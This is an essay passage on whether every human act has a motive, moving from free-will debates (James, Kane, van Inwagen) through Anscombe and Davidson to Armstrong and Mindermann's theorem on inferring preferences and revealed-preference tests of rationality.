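The example doesn't show that both walks were possible, however. Two films of the same roulette spin could look equally natural even if the ball landed on red in one and black in the other. No viewer could tell which film was fake, but one must be if the laws of motion are strict and the spin was exactly the same. A determinist can likewise say that only one of the two walks was possible, even though both seem natural.

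James would not have been surprised by this answer, because he thought no external evidence could decide the matter. We can learn from facts what happened, but not whether something else could have happened instead. His reasons for believing in chance were moral. In a later part of the lecture, which he reprinted in *The Will to Believe*, he discussed a man in Brockton who murdered his wife because she bored him. We regret the murder and think something else ought to have happened. If determinism is true, nothing else could have happened, and James thought we must then either accept a world in which what ought to happen is impossible or give up our regret. He believed we may treat whichever view seems more rational to us, morally as well as scientifically, as the truer one. Anyone who rejects that assumption can find determinism depressing and still think it true.

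### Kane's torn decisions

The American philosopher Robert Kane was more interested in important undetermined choices than in trivial ones like James's route home. In *The Significance of Free Will* (1996), he describes a businesswoman who is hurrying to a meeting that is important for her career when she sees someone being attacked in an alley. She wants to stop and help, but she also wants to get to the meeting.

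Kane suggests that the woman's conflict stirs up activity in her brain that makes it sensitive to tiny, undetermined events in her nerve cells. In effect, she is trying to make both choices at once, and each effort interferes with the other. She may stop because she wants to help the victim, or walk on because she wants to succeed at work. Either way, she does something she was trying to do, for her own reason, and nothing beforehand determined which she would do.

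Kane did not think that all free acts are undetermined. He thought that a person partly forms her own character through undetermined choices, and that her later acts may follow inevitably from that character and still be free. Robert Owen's follower told Mill that even a person's desire to improve his character comes from his circumstances. Kane could reply that circumstances gave the businesswoman both of her desires but did not determine which one she acted on.

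Her situation also differs from the ass's. Adding a handful of hay to one bundle gives the ass a reason to prefer it, but the businesswoman will probably be just as torn if we make the meeting slightly more important. Her two motives are therefore not exactly equal, since a small addition would tip the balance between equal motives. They seem to be so unlike that no precise scale ranks them, which was Reid's point about money and fame.

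Kane's account of the brain is a conjecture. A determinist can instead say that the woman has good reasons on both sides and feels torn between them, but that some detail of her state that morning, such as how well she slept, settles what she does. She would feel equally torn whether or not the outcome was already fixed, so the feeling is not evidence for either account.

### Replaying the decision

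Peter van Inwagen, another American philosopher, believes that people have free will. In *Metaphysics*, van Inwagen (2009) compares a decision to a fork in a road and says that a person has free will if she can sometimes take more than one of the forks. But he thinks it is a mystery how an undetermined choice can be up to the person who makes it. He explains why with a thought experiment much like James's, except that he repeats the decision many more times.

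Van Inwagen's *Free Will Remains a Mystery* (2000), in a passage quoted in Peped's *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism*, describes a woman called Alice who has to decide whether to lie or tell the truth. Each time she decides, the universe returns to its earlier state and she decides again. She tells the truth in 53 of the first 101 replays and in 493 of the first 1,001, and lies in the rest. A fair coin tossed 1,001 times would land heads about 500 times, with a typical deviation of about 16, so Alice's results are what a coin might produce. Van Inwagen thinks that anyone watching would conclude that the next replay was a matter of chance.

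The proportions need not be equal. Pruss (2022), in *The replay argument against agential control*, uses a figure of 30 per cent, so Alice would tell the truth in about 300 of 1,000 replays. She starts every replay with the same wish to be honest and the same fear of the consequences. In the replays where she tells the truth, her wish to be honest explains why she does. But the wish is just as strong in the replays where she lies, so it seems unable to explain why she tells the truth *rather than* lying.

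Philosophers call this the luck objection. Shabo defends it in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, arguing that nobody can plausibly distinguish undetermined choices from the results of an openly random process, which no one would regard as exercises of free will. Watts considers a much older version of the objection, that a will choosing between equal options without a reason would choose by mere chance. He answers that "chance" is a word for physical effects whose causes we cannot see. His answer does not help with Alice, because her will was in the same state at the start of every replay.

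Many defenders of undetermined choice reply that a reason can explain an act without explaining why the agent did it rather than something else. We accept such explanations elsewhere. The clerk's tablets very probably explain his gambling, although most patients on the same drugs never develop the problem. Alice's motives also explain more than the objection suggests. If she never bursts into song or walks out in 1,000 replays, her motives explain why she told the truth rather than doing either. They may also explain how often she tells the truth. If a less honest Alice would have told the truth in only 50 replays, the real Alice's honesty explains why she told it in 300.

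I think this reply shows that motives can explain undetermined choices, but only partly. We suspect that some further difference between the clerk and the other patients would explain why he gambles and they do not, and doctors might one day find it. But there is no further difference between the replays, because we have assumed that they all begin in exactly the same state. If the choice really is undetermined, nobody could ever explain it fully.

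Kane gives a different reply, using the example of a man who brings his arm down on a glass table, meaning to break it, when an undetermined event in his nerves makes it uncertain whether he will hit it hard enough. If the table breaks, he cannot excuse himself by saying that it was only luck, because he did what he was trying to do. The example shows that chance can play a part in an act without making it any less the agent's own. But the man was trying to do only one thing, so his case doesn't explain why the businesswoman, who was trying to do two, succeeded in one rather than the other.

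Followers of Reid would say that Alice herself settles whether she lies or tells the truth, since she, and not any event inside her, causes her choice. Van Inwagen thinks this changes nothing, because we can suppose that Alice herself causes all 1,001 choices and the results will still be 493 truths and 508 lies.

Pruss distinguishes three patterns that the replays might show. In one, the proportion of replays in which Alice tells the truth settles somewhere between none and all. Her results fit this pattern and look like chance, but no other results would look like a free choice either. If she had told the truth every time, we would suspect that she could not have lied. If the proportion had never settled, her behaviour would have looked even more erratic. The appearance of chance is therefore weaker evidence against her freedom than it first seems. This argument defends only her freedom,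 however, and does not explain why she told the truth in one replay and lied in the next.

A determinist would expect Alice to do the same thing in every replay. But even then, her motives might not explain why she told the truth rather than lied. Perhaps she tells the truth 1,000 times out of 1,000 only because a door slams just as she is about to lie and startles her into honesty. Her choice would then have a full explanation, but the slamming door, rather than her motives, would explain why she didn't lie.

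### Trying to act without a motive

James doubted that anyone is ever tempted to do something utterly unconnected with the rest of the world, but two novelists invented characters who come close to feeling this temptation. The narrator of Fyodor Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground* (1864), a retired civil servant, mocks Buckle by name and attacks people who expect science to list all human actions in advance in tables, like logarithms. He asks what freedom he would have left if someone proved by calculation that he thumbed his nose at a man because he could not help it. He claims that a man will deliberately do something stupid and harmful to show that he is not a piano key, and that if the tables predicted this too, the man would go mad on purpose.

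The underground man says that people value their own free choice above all the advantages on the economists' lists. He is arguing against the idea that people always pursue their interests, and a man who ruins himself to prove his independence is a good counterexample to it. But his defiance has a motive, and he doesn't say otherwise, so it doesn't show that any act lacks one.

Lafcadio, in André Gide's *Les Caves du Vatican* (1914), comes closer. He is alone at night in a railway carriage with a stranger, Fleurissoire, and it occurs to him that he could push the man out. He has nothing to gain by it, and he reflects that a crime without a motive would puzzle the police. He decides to spare Fleurissoire if he can count slowly to twelve before he sees a light in the countryside. He sees one at ten and pushes Fleurissoire out. But Gide also tells us that Lafcadio is curious about himself and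 wants to know whether he would go through with it, and that curiosity is a motive.

Hume's answer to the man who raises his arm to show his liberty also applies to anyone who tries to act without a motive. The attempt fails because the wish to act without a motive is itself a motive.

But the wish to prove oneself free does not settle every detail of an act. Watts imagines refuting a fatalist by pointing a finger up or down as he pleases. Either direction would serve his purpose equally well, he says, so if he points up, it is not because up seemed better. His wish to refute the fatalist explains why he pointed, but not why he pointed up. Lafcadio also faced a choice that his motives left open, and he made it depend on a light in the countryside. Watts thought that an arbitrary act of will was enough to settle the direction. A determinist would suspect that something in his arm or his surroundings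 made it slightly easier to point up. If so, something other than a motive caused him to point up.

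## The view that an act can have causes without having a motive

Some philosophers accept that everything people do has causes, but deny that the causes are always motives. When Watts's debater points his finger up, for example, something other than a motive may make him point up instead of down. These philosophers think such cases are common. Stone (2014), in *Non-Reasoned Decision-Making*, says that we can usually describe the causes of human behaviour as reasons, but that a person's reasons sometimes don't single out one option. People who hold this view accept the professor's first claim and reject his second. They can still accept the third, because constitution and circumstances might allow only one act even where motives would allow several.

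In 1971, the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt introduced "wanton" as a technical term for an agent that does not care which of its desires moves it. Such an agent could have a motive for everything it does.

### Picking a tin of soup

A shopper wants tomato soup and finds a row of tins with the same label and price. In "Picking and Choosing" (1977), Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser argue that he cannot choose between them. By their definition, which Sunstein quotes in *Picking vs. Choosing*, people choose only when differences in their preferences determine what they take. The shopper would rather have any of the tins than none, so he has a motive for taking a tin. But he doesn't prefer one tin to another, so he *picks* one without a motive for taking that one in particular.

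In a review of *Normal Rationality*, a collection of Ullmann-Margalit's essays, Pettigrew points out that picking is more common than we might expect, because people often don't know or care about the differences between their options. So picking doesn't require the exact duplicates that Leibniz thought nobody would ever find.

When a shopper has no reason to prefer one tin to another, something must still cause him to take the one he does. Stone (2011), in *The Concept of Picking*, says the picker falls back on "a causal process unrelated to reasons". The cause might be which hand is free or where the shopper happens to be looking. *Evidence of change of intention in picking situations* reports a laboratory version in which a masked arrow gave people an intention to press one of two buttons when it made no difference which they pressed. Stone distinguishes picking from acting on a brute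 desire. A shopper who fancies the tin on the left has a motive for taking it, even if he can't justify his preference.

Many people avoid the problem by adopting a rule, such as always taking the tin on the left. The shopper adopted this rule because he had no preference, but someone who watched him for a year might conclude that he prefers tins on the left. Economists who infer people's preferences from what they take would make the same mistake. His motive for adopting a rule was to avoid dithering in front of the shelf, but always taking the tin on the right would have saved him just as much time. He could toss a coin instead, but he would first have to decide whether heads meant left or right.

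Picking does little to undermine the professor's view, however. Like Watts's pointing finger, it shows that a motive can leave some feature of an act unexplained, but it doesn't show that an act can lack a motive altogether.

### "For no particular reason"

A better candidate is an act for which the agent can give no reason. Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, when it is a request for the agent's reason for acting. The question doesn't apply if the agent can truthfully answer "I did not know I was doing that". The driver who shuts off steam at the closed halt could say this, so by her test he does not shut it off intentionally. The question also doesn't apply to involuntary movements, such as the jerk people sometimes give as they fall asleep.

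Anscombe thought that the question "Why?" still applies when the answer is "For no particular reason". Singh, in *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons*, quotes her comparison with the question of how much money she has in her pocket, which still applies when the answer is "None". Suppose a train driver drums his fingers on the side of the cab while he waits at a signal. He knows he is drumming and could stop if he liked, but when the fireman asks why, he says there is no particular reason. On Anscombe's account, he is drumming intentionally but not for a reason.

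In *Actions and questions*, O'Brien objects to the comparison. If someone asks why you stole the tarts and you say you didn't, you have corrected the question instead of answering it. Zero answers "How much money?" because it is an amount, but "No reason" doesn't answer "Why are you raising your hand?" because it doesn't give a reason. O'Brien concludes that Anscombe's question does not apply to every intentional act. This is a good objection to her definition of intentional action, but it doesn't count against the example of the driver's drumming, since O'Brien also thinks that people can drum their fingers intentionally and for no reason.

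The driver's answer proves only that he knows of no motive, as with Spinoza's examples. He may be impatient with the signal. In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), the American philosopher Donald Davidson suggested that a person who says he did something for no reason may mean only that he had no *further* reason, beyond wanting to do it. On this reading, the driver drums because he wants to drum. But Davidson allows that we can infer this want just from the act being intentional. If we need no other evidence for it, "every intentional act has a motive" may be true, but we learn nothing new about the driver from it.

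Anscombe thought that "For no particular reason" is not always an intelligible answer. She imagines someone who hunts out all the green books in his house and spreads them carefully on the roof. If he said he had no particular reason, we would think he was joking or trying to mystify us. She also argued that if people always gave this answer, there would be no such thing as intentional action, so acts done for no reason can only be exceptions.

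Stopping a train is more like putting the books on the roof than like drumming one's fingers. The driver has to shut off the steam, apply the brake, and then face the passengers and his employers. If he told them that he had no particular reason, they would suspect, perhaps wrongly, that he was hiding something or was ill. Anscombe argues that we could not understand such a man, but it doesn't follow that he had a motive.

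### Acts that express a feeling

People overcome by strong feelings also do elaborate things that seem to serve no purpose. In "Arational Actions" (1991), the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse describes a woman, Jane, who in a wave of hatred for another woman, Joan, tears at Joan's photograph and gouges out the eyes. Jane knows what she is doing and aims for the eyes, so the act is intentional. But it doesn't hurt Joan, and Jane doesn't think it will.

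Hursthouse was arguing against Davidson's account of acting for a reason. Bloom (2010), in *Explaining Emotional Outbursts*, summarises that account with the example of a man who turns on a light because he wants to illuminate his room and believes this will do so. To explain Jane's act in the same way, we need a belief that connects damaging the photograph with something she wants. A belief in magic would do, but she has none. She might want to relieve her feelings, but Hursthouse denies that people who act like this must have any such purpose. Hursthouse holds that Jane does it because she is in the grip of hatred, and that this explains the act as well as anything else could.

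Bloom defends Davidson, whose account requires only that the agent want to perform an action of a certain type and believe that her action is of that type. Jane might simply want to gouge out the eyes in the photograph and believe that she is doing so. *Voodoo dolls and angry lions* (2015) rejects this kind of defence, arguing that a belief and a desire are neither necessary nor sufficient to cause an emotional act such as kicking a door in anger. They might not be sufficient because a man could want to kick a door all week, and know how to do it, but not kick it until he lost his temper.

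Bennett (2021), in *The problem of expressive action*, sets out several challenges to explaining expressive acts by the agent's reasons. When a man kicks a door in anger, a purpose may be the wrong explanation, and if his anger is enough to explain the kick, a purpose adds nothing. There may also be no further reasons to give for why people act as they do out of a particular emotion. One possible reply is that expressive acts aim to do justice to how grave or joyful a situation is. This seems plausible for a mourner who covers the mirrors in the house, but much less so for a man kicking a door.

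Jane does have a motive in the sense used for the driver, because she wants to destroy the eyes in the photograph. We also have better evidence for this than for the driver's supposed wish to drum his fingers, since she would probably try to get the photograph back if someone snatched it away, whereas he would hardly notice having to stop when the signal changed. But her motive explains very little, because it leaves open why she wants to destroy a piece of paper. She wants to because she hates Joan, not because she hopes to achieve anything by it. Hursthouse's examples are therefore stronger evidence that motives don't always explain most of an act than that some acts have no motive.

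### Doing wrong because it is wrong

The Christian theologian Augustine describes an apparently pointless theft in his *Confessions*, written around 400. When he was sixteen, he and some friends stripped a pear tree one night and threw most of the fruit to pigs. He had better pears at home, and he says he took no pleasure in the stolen ones and loved only the wrongdoing. Augustine says that even the Roman conspirator Catiline had a purpose for his cruelty. The historian Sallust accused Catiline of being cruel for nothing, but added that he wanted to keep himself in practice.

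But Augustine keeps looking for a motive, and he finds two. He enjoyed the false sense of freedom of doing something forbidden and getting away with it. He also enjoyed the company, and insists that he would never have done it alone. By the end of his account, the theft no longer looks motiveless.

Edgar Allan Poe's story "The Imp of the Perverse" (1845) is a harder case. Its narrator murders a man for his estate with a poisoned candle and goes unsuspected for years. One day he tells himself that he is safe as long as he isn't fool enough to confess. The thought terrifies him, and he runs through the crowded streets and blurts out the whole story. He blames a tendency he calls perverseness, "a motive not *motivirt*" (German for "motivated"), which makes people do things because they should not. He is about to hang, so he has an interest in presenting himself as its victim. Still, many people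 who have felt an urge to jump from the edge of a cliff will recognise something in his description.

Both cases seem to conflict with an old doctrine, which goes back to Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas, that anyone who wants something sees some good in it. Anscombe defended a version of this doctrine. She argued that if a man says he wants a saucer of mud, we won't understand him until he tells us what is desirable about it, though his answer might be a very bad one. She thought that even the Satan of Milton's *Paradise Lost*, who says "Evil be thou my good", could answer that defying God keeps his will free. That answer is close to the first motive Augustine found for stealing the pears.

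David Velleman, in "The Guise of the Good" (1992), complained that this makes him "a rather sappy Satan", who is still at heart a lover of the good. Velleman argued that to want something is to regard it as something to bring about, which is different from judging it to be good. A man in despair may want to do something precisely because it is worthless. Michael Stocker had already argued in "Desiring the Bad" (1979) that what a person wants need not match what he values. One of his examples is a politician who once devoted himself to relieving suffering around the world and still knows how much good he could do, but no longer has any desire to do it.

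A defender of the old doctrine can reply that the man in despair sees his act as fitting, or at least as a relief. But this reply risks stretching "good" to cover anything that could attract anyone, which would reduce the doctrine to little more than the claim that people want what attracts them.

Even if Stocker and Velleman are right, Augustine's theft could have had a motive. A boy who steals because stealing is wrong wants to do wrong. Their arguments therefore add to the possible motives for stopping a train, since the driver might stop it just because the rule book forbids it. Poe's narrator is different because he dreads confessing and tries hard not to. We could say that part of him wanted to confess, but the thought of confessing may instead have brought on the confession, much as the thought of yawning can bring on a yawn. Nothing in the story rules out this second reading, on which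 his confession had a cause but no motive.

### Davidson on reasons and causes

Anscombe thought that a motive that explains an act is not a cause of it. As Singh explains, she held that we interpret an act by giving its motive, which makes sense of the act from the agent's point of view. On this view, when we say that a man's love of truth caused him to speak up, we mean only that he was being true to that love by speaking up.

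Davidson replied in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" that a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, but not do it for that reason. Suppose the driver wants to see the river, and also wants to make the guard, whom he dislikes, late for his supper. Either wish would make sense of his stopping on the bridge, but he may have stopped only to see the river. Davidson thought the difference between the two wishes must be that only the first caused him to stop. Anyone who denies that reasons are causes has to find some other difference.

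But a wish can cause a movement without being the motive for it. In a later paper, "Freedom to Act" (1973), Davidson imagined a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that letting go would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens and the other man falls. His wish caused the fall, but it wasn't his motive for letting go, because he didn't let go on purpose. Davidson concluded that a wish must cause an act in the right way to be its motive, and he despaired of spelling out what that way is. Singh says that Anscombe regarded problems of this kind as fatal to the causal view.

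If the driver's wish to see the river caused him to stop, we might expect a law that connects such wishes with such stops. In "Mental Events" (1970), Davidson argued that there is no strict law of this kind. He also accepted that mental events cause physical ones, and that a strict law covers every case in which one event causes another. These three claims seem inconsistent.

His solution was that a law applies to events only under certain descriptions. In the earlier paper he had imagined that a hurricane, reported on page 5 of one newspaper on Tuesday, causes a catastrophe, reported on page 13 of another on Wednesday. The event reported on page 5 caused the event reported on page 13, but nobody would look for a law about events reported on those pages. The laws that apply are about things such as wind and pressure. Similarly, Davidson thought that the driver's wish must have a physical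 description, presumably as an event in his brain, and that the strict law connecting this event with the stop would use only physical terms. He called this position *anomalous monism*. It is monism because every mental event is also a physical event, and anomalous because no strict laws govern mental events as such.

Davidson argued that scientists could not discover strict laws about wishes, because we can't find out what a person wants without also considering what he believes, and we interpret both on the assumption that he is largely reasonable. If the driver says that he wants to be on time but stops at every bridge, we may decide that he doesn't want to be on time, that he has misread the timetable, or that he was joking. We choose whichever explanation makes the most sense of him as a whole. We don't assume that an engine is reasonable when we measure its boiler pressure. Davidson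 thought that concepts which answer to such different standards could not fit together in a strict law.

An act might therefore be physically determined in every detail even though no account of its motives fully explains it. A man who wants to see a river and has the chance will usually stop to look, but we cannot say that he always will. A cramp or a stroke might prevent him, and nobody could describe either using only words for what people want and believe. Davidson would thus reject Mill's claim that thorough knowledge of a man's character and motives would make his conduct as predictable as a physical event.

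Davidson agreed with much of what the professor says. He held that two events could not differ mentally without also differing physically, so two physically identical cowards would feel the same fear. If the strict laws are deterministic, as "Mental Events" takes them to be, the cowards would also run away in the same way. He also thought that every intentional act has a motive, since on his account to act intentionally is to act for a reason. But he denied that the full explanation of an act, if it has one, could be in terms of motives.

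### Whether motives do any work

Many critics, including the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, objected that Davidson's account gives motives no role in causing acts. If the strict law that connects the driver's brain with the stop covers only physical features, it seems not to matter that one of the events in his brain was a wish to see the river. Fred Dretske compared the problem to a soprano whose high note shatters a glass. The same sounds would have shattered it even if her words had meant something else or nothing.

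In "Thinking Causes" (1993), Davidson replied that events cause other events however we describe them. If the wish is the event in the brain, and that event caused the stop, then the wish caused the stop. He thought it made no sense to ask whether it did so *as* a wish or *as* a physical event. He added that mental features make a difference, because a driver without the wish would also have been in a different physical state and so might not have stopped.

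The first part of this reply does not fully meet the objection. The soprano's singing caused the glass to shatter, however we describe it, but we can still ask which features of the singing mattered, and those were its pitch and volume. The second part isn't decisive either. If the soprano had wanted to say something else, she would have sung different words, and perhaps the glass would have survived, but that would not show that the meaning of the original words broke it.

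If the critics are right about Davidson's theory, the problem affects every act. The driver's wish for food and warmth would explain his going to work no better than his wish to see the river explains his stopping. Few people would accept that conclusion, since an employer can get drivers to turn up by offering better wages. Kim took this conclusion as a reason to reject Davidson's theory, but still believed that motives matter.

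### Murder without apparent motive

In *Murder Without Apparent Motive* (1960), Satten, Menninger and colleagues at the Menninger Foundation in Kansas discussed four men convicted of apparently senseless killings. They found that such killers had very weak impulse control, shallow emotions, violent fantasies and periods of altered consciousness, and tended to confuse fantasy with reality. They traced all this to extreme violence by the parents and severe emotional deprivation early in life. In their view, tension built up in the murderer before he met the victim, and the victim then unknowingly set off the killing by fitting into the murderer's unconscious conflicts.

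Most of this explanation consists of causes that are not motives. A violent childhood and weak self-control are not things a killer wants or aims at. The unconscious conflicts are less clear, because they may involve wishes that the killer doesn't know he has. Some of the killings had a more obvious motive than the title suggests. According to Truman Capote's *In Cold Blood* (1966), which summarises the four cases, one man beat a boy to death because he imagined that the boy was making fun of him. That is a motive, though it is absurdly out of proportion to the act.

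The greater weakness is that the researchers started with men who had already killed and looked back for an explanation. Suppose a thousand men in Kansas had violent parents, shallow emotions and poor self-control, and four of them committed senseless murders. The description would fit the other 996 men as well as it fit the murderers. Satten and colleagues acknowledge the problem, since they leave it to future research to distinguish these murderers from people with similar disturbances who do not kill. Without a comparison group like the one in the Luxembourg study of Parkinson's patients, a study of four murderers cannot show even that senseless killing is more common among men whose parents were violent.

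The claim about victims is weaker still. Once a man has killed someone, a psychiatrist who knows his history can probably find some way in which the victim resembled a parent or stood for something the man feared. But the killer must also have met hundreds of people he did not kill, and some of them presumably fitted his conflicts just as well. The explanation would be more convincing if the psychiatrist could have said beforehand which of them was in danger.

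## Whether the claim that there is always a motive can be tested

The claim that every act has a motive may be untestable, because its defenders can suggest a motive for any act. Similarly, a psychiatrist who can connect any victim with a killer's unconscious conflicts can explain any murder. If a driver stops his train on a bridge, a defender of the claim can say that he wanted to see the river. If there is no river, the defender can say that he wanted a rest, or to annoy the guard, or to prove that he could stop. Reid thought it circular to judge a motive's strength by whether it prevails, and here the defender infers even the motive's existence from the act that it is supposed to explain.

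The philosopher Karl Popper made this complaint about the psychology of Alfred Adler, who traced much of human behaviour to feelings of inferiority. Popper imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. Adler could say that both men felt inferior and needed to prove their daring, the first by committing a crime and the second by attempting the rescue. A theory that fits both acts equally well gives us no reason to expect one rather than the other.

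If the claim that there is always a motive can't be tested, it may still be true, and it may be useful as advice to keep looking for motives. But the acts it has been used to explain would not be evidence for it.

### Three accounts of the same stop

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this complaint into a theorem. They were interested in whether an AI system could learn what people want by watching what they do, given that people often act foolishly. They divide the explanation of a person's behaviour into two parts. The *reward function*, R, gives every action in every situation a number for how much the person wants it. The *planner*, p, turns those wants into actions, and includes all the person's skill, bias and muddle. Together they produce the person's *policy*, π, which lists what he does in each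 situation:

p(R) = π.

In the terms used for the engine driver, R stands for his motives and p for the part of his constitution that turns motives into acts.

An observer can see only what the driver does. Armstrong and Mindermann assume, in the observer's favor, that the observer already knows the driver's whole policy π, so further watching would add nothing. Even then, any reward function is compatible with π. The one-line proof is that there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and produces π.

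They construct three pairs that fit any behaviour, including the driver's. In the first, he wanted to stop and acted well. His reward function gives 1 to whatever he does in each situation and 0 to everything else, and his planner picks the action with the highest number. In the second, he wanted to go on and acted perversely. His reward function gives −1 to whatever he does and 0 to everything else, and his planner picks the action with the lowest number. In the third, he wanted nothing. Every action gets 0, and he simply stops on the bridge.

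All three pairs predict the same stops on the same bridges. The first makes "every act has a motive" true of anything that behaves at all, including the engine, while the third makes "no act has a motive" true of the same behaviour. If we may choose the planner freely, observation gives us no reason to prefer either claim.

The difficulty arises even with ordinary motives, so it can't be avoided by objecting that wanting to do exactly what one does is not a real motive, or that nobody is perverse in everything. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and must decide whether to match his bet or fold. She can lose only if he holds the two remaining tens, but he has been playing very confidently. She matches the bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that he probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may want to charm him by letting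 him win, and have judged from his manner that he does have them. These two motives are opposites, but either would lead her to match the bet.

### Why the simplest account may be wrong

When several theories fit the facts, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this preference does not help, at least if we measure a theory's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

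In any pair that fits the driver, applying the planner to the reward function reproduces his policy. The pair must therefore contain enough information to reproduce the policy, and cannot be much simpler than it. Each of the three artificial pairs is the policy plus a few lines of program, so all three are about as simple as a pair can be.

A sensible account of the driver would also have to specify which of his stops were mistakes, and how large each mistake was by his own standards. Such details are usually messy. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of what a person really wants must identify which of these offers were errors, while a program that lists his actions does not have to.

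Simplicity also doesn't distinguish a motive from its opposite. If we reverse the sign of every number in a sensible reward function, and change the planner so that it pursues the opposite of whatever reward function it is given, the behaviour stays the same and the program is only slightly longer. The explanation that a man loves rivers and acts sensibly is about as simple as the explanation that he hates rivers and always acts against his wishes.

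Armstrong and Mindermann prove only one half of this argument, that the artificial pairs are among the simplest, given a reasonable programming language. They conjecture that a sensible pair is more complex, but offer only informal reasons. The length of a program also depends on the language, so someone could invent a language in which a single symbol stood for the sensible account of the driver, but they would have to know that account first.

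Even if every pair predicts the same behaviour, the choice between them matters to anyone who wants to do the driver a favour. If he acted well, the railway company might build him a halt on the bridge. If he acted perversely, a halt there is what he least wants, and if he wants nothing, no halt can please him. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result on how badly a helper can go wrong without knowing what someone wants. Whatever the helper does, there is some set of wants for which the loss is at least half of the greatest loss possible.

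### Miscalculated influences or a miscalculated man

The professor's railway company faces this problem when it tries to explain why the driver stopped. It can tell that it miscalculated the influences on the driver, the driver himself, or both, but it can't tell which. Low pay or a passion for rivers would explain the stop equally well. If the company miscalculated the driver, it could have been wrong about his reward function, which would include a passion for rivers, or about his planner, which would include something like the flaw in an engine.

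Suppose the company doubles the driver's wages and he never stops on the bridge again. He may want money and not have been getting enough of it, but the result would be the same if he hated money and always did the opposite of what would get him what he wanted. We naturally choose the first explanation because we assume that people usually want money and usually take obvious steps to get what they want. The experiment supports that explanation only if we already make those assumptions.

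Armstrong and Mindermann call them *normative assumptions*, because they concern which wants and actions are reasonable. Davidson made a similar assumption when he said that we interpret people as largely reasonable. An assumption about wants, such as that drivers want food and warmth, rules out the account on which the driver wants nothing. An assumption about competence, such as that people rarely defeat their own purposes, rules out the account on which he is perverse. To decide between low pay and a passion for rivers, we would also have to assume that his wants stay much the same from day to day, so that his behaviour on other bridges is evidence about his behaviour on this one.

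These assumptions have some basis, since a driver who systematically avoided food would starve. But this supports only assumptions about basic needs, and it would be rash to infer that people want whatever helped their ancestors survive. People also disagree about what is reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour.

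Looking inside the agent may also help. If we could read the procedure Alice followed, we might find that it used only the cards and matched the bet when she was likely to win, which would suggest that she wanted the money. If it used only Bob's manner and matched the bet when she was likely to lose, that would suggest that she wanted to please him. But we would first have to know which parts of the procedure represented the cards and which represented Bob's manner, and nobody can yet work this out for a human brain.

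### Two lunches

Economists have a precise test of one set of assumptions about motives. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed inferring what people prefer from what they buy, an approach called *revealed preference*. It assumes that a buyer has fixed preferences, acts on them, and would rather have more than less.

Suppose the driver buys pies and buns for lunch. On Monday a pie costs two pence and a bun costs one. He takes two pies and one bun, which cost him

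2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5 pence.

One pie and two buns would have cost him 4 pence, leaving a penny to spare. If he prefers more to less, he would have liked that lunch better with another penny's worth of food. Since he turned down even the larger lunch, he must prefer two pies and one bun to one pie and two buns.

On Tuesday the prices are swapped, so a pie costs one penny and a bun costs two. He buys one pie and two buns, again for 5 pence, although two pies and one bun would have cost 4 pence. By the same reasoning, he must prefer one pie and two buns to two pies and one bun. No fixed preference for more food over less can fit both lunches.

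The general rule is the *generalized axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP. Suppose a buyer's choices show, directly or through a chain of other choices, that he likes one bundle of goods at least as much as a second. GARP then requires that the first bundle was no cheaper when he bought the second. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some fixed scale of preferences, on which more is better, would have led the buyer to make them.

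This test is all-or-nothing, so Afriat also devised an *efficiency index* that measures how badly a buyer fails. We reduce the buyer's assumed budget on each occasion by the same proportion until the contradiction disappears. The driver spent 5 pence each day, and the lunch he rejected cost 4. If we assume he had only 80 per cent of his money, he could afford the rejected lunch with nothing left over, so we can no longer infer that he strictly preferred the lunch he took. His index is therefore 0.8. A buyer with no contradictions scores 1, but *Revealed Rationality* (2026) notes that a buyer who fails GARP can also score 1 if a rejected bundle cost exactly as much as the chosen one.

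The driver's lunches show that the assumptions can fail, but two purchases are usually a weak test of them. If the canteen sold pies and buns by weight and he divided his 5 pence between them at random each day, he would contradict himself only if he spent more than two-thirds of his money on the more expensive food on both days. The chance of that is 1/3 × 1/3, or one in nine. Passing the test would therefore be poor evidence that he had any preferences about lunch.

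### Twenty-five choices in Dutch households

A test with more choices is much harder to pass by luck. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) tested 1,182 adults from a panel that represents the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each person completed 25 rounds, dividing points between two accounts in each. The number of points they had to give up in one account to gain a point in the other varied from round to round. At the end, the researchers picked one round at random for each person, picked one of its two accounts with equal chance, and paid a quarter of a euro for each point in that account.

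The average index was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by an average of about 12 per cent to remove a person's contradictions. In the online appendix, Choi and colleagues report that only 22.8 per cent of the participants had no contradictions, while 45.2 per cent scored above 0.95, a threshold that the economist Hal Varian had suggested. They also simulated 25,000 people choosing at random, who averaged 0.659 and all violated GARP.

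The hypothesis of fixed preferences was therefore strictly false of more than three-quarters of the participants. It still did well as an approximation, since more than half of the participants scored above 0.925, compared with only about 5 per cent of the random choosers. This partial success is informative because the hypothesis could have failed much worse.

A high score doesn't show that a person's choices were sensible. Someone who put every point into the same account in every round would score 1, even though this often meant buying the more expensive of two equally good chances. Choi and colleagues found that 29 people did this almost every time. To catch such cases, they combined each person's choices with a copy in which the accounts were swapped, and the average score fell to 0.733.

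They also suggest that some people may have failed because they miscalculated or slipped with the mouse, and others because they followed a rough rule to save effort. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth, after adjustment for income, education and other factors. This suggests that low scores partly reflect poor decision-making, although fickle tastes might also cost a household money.

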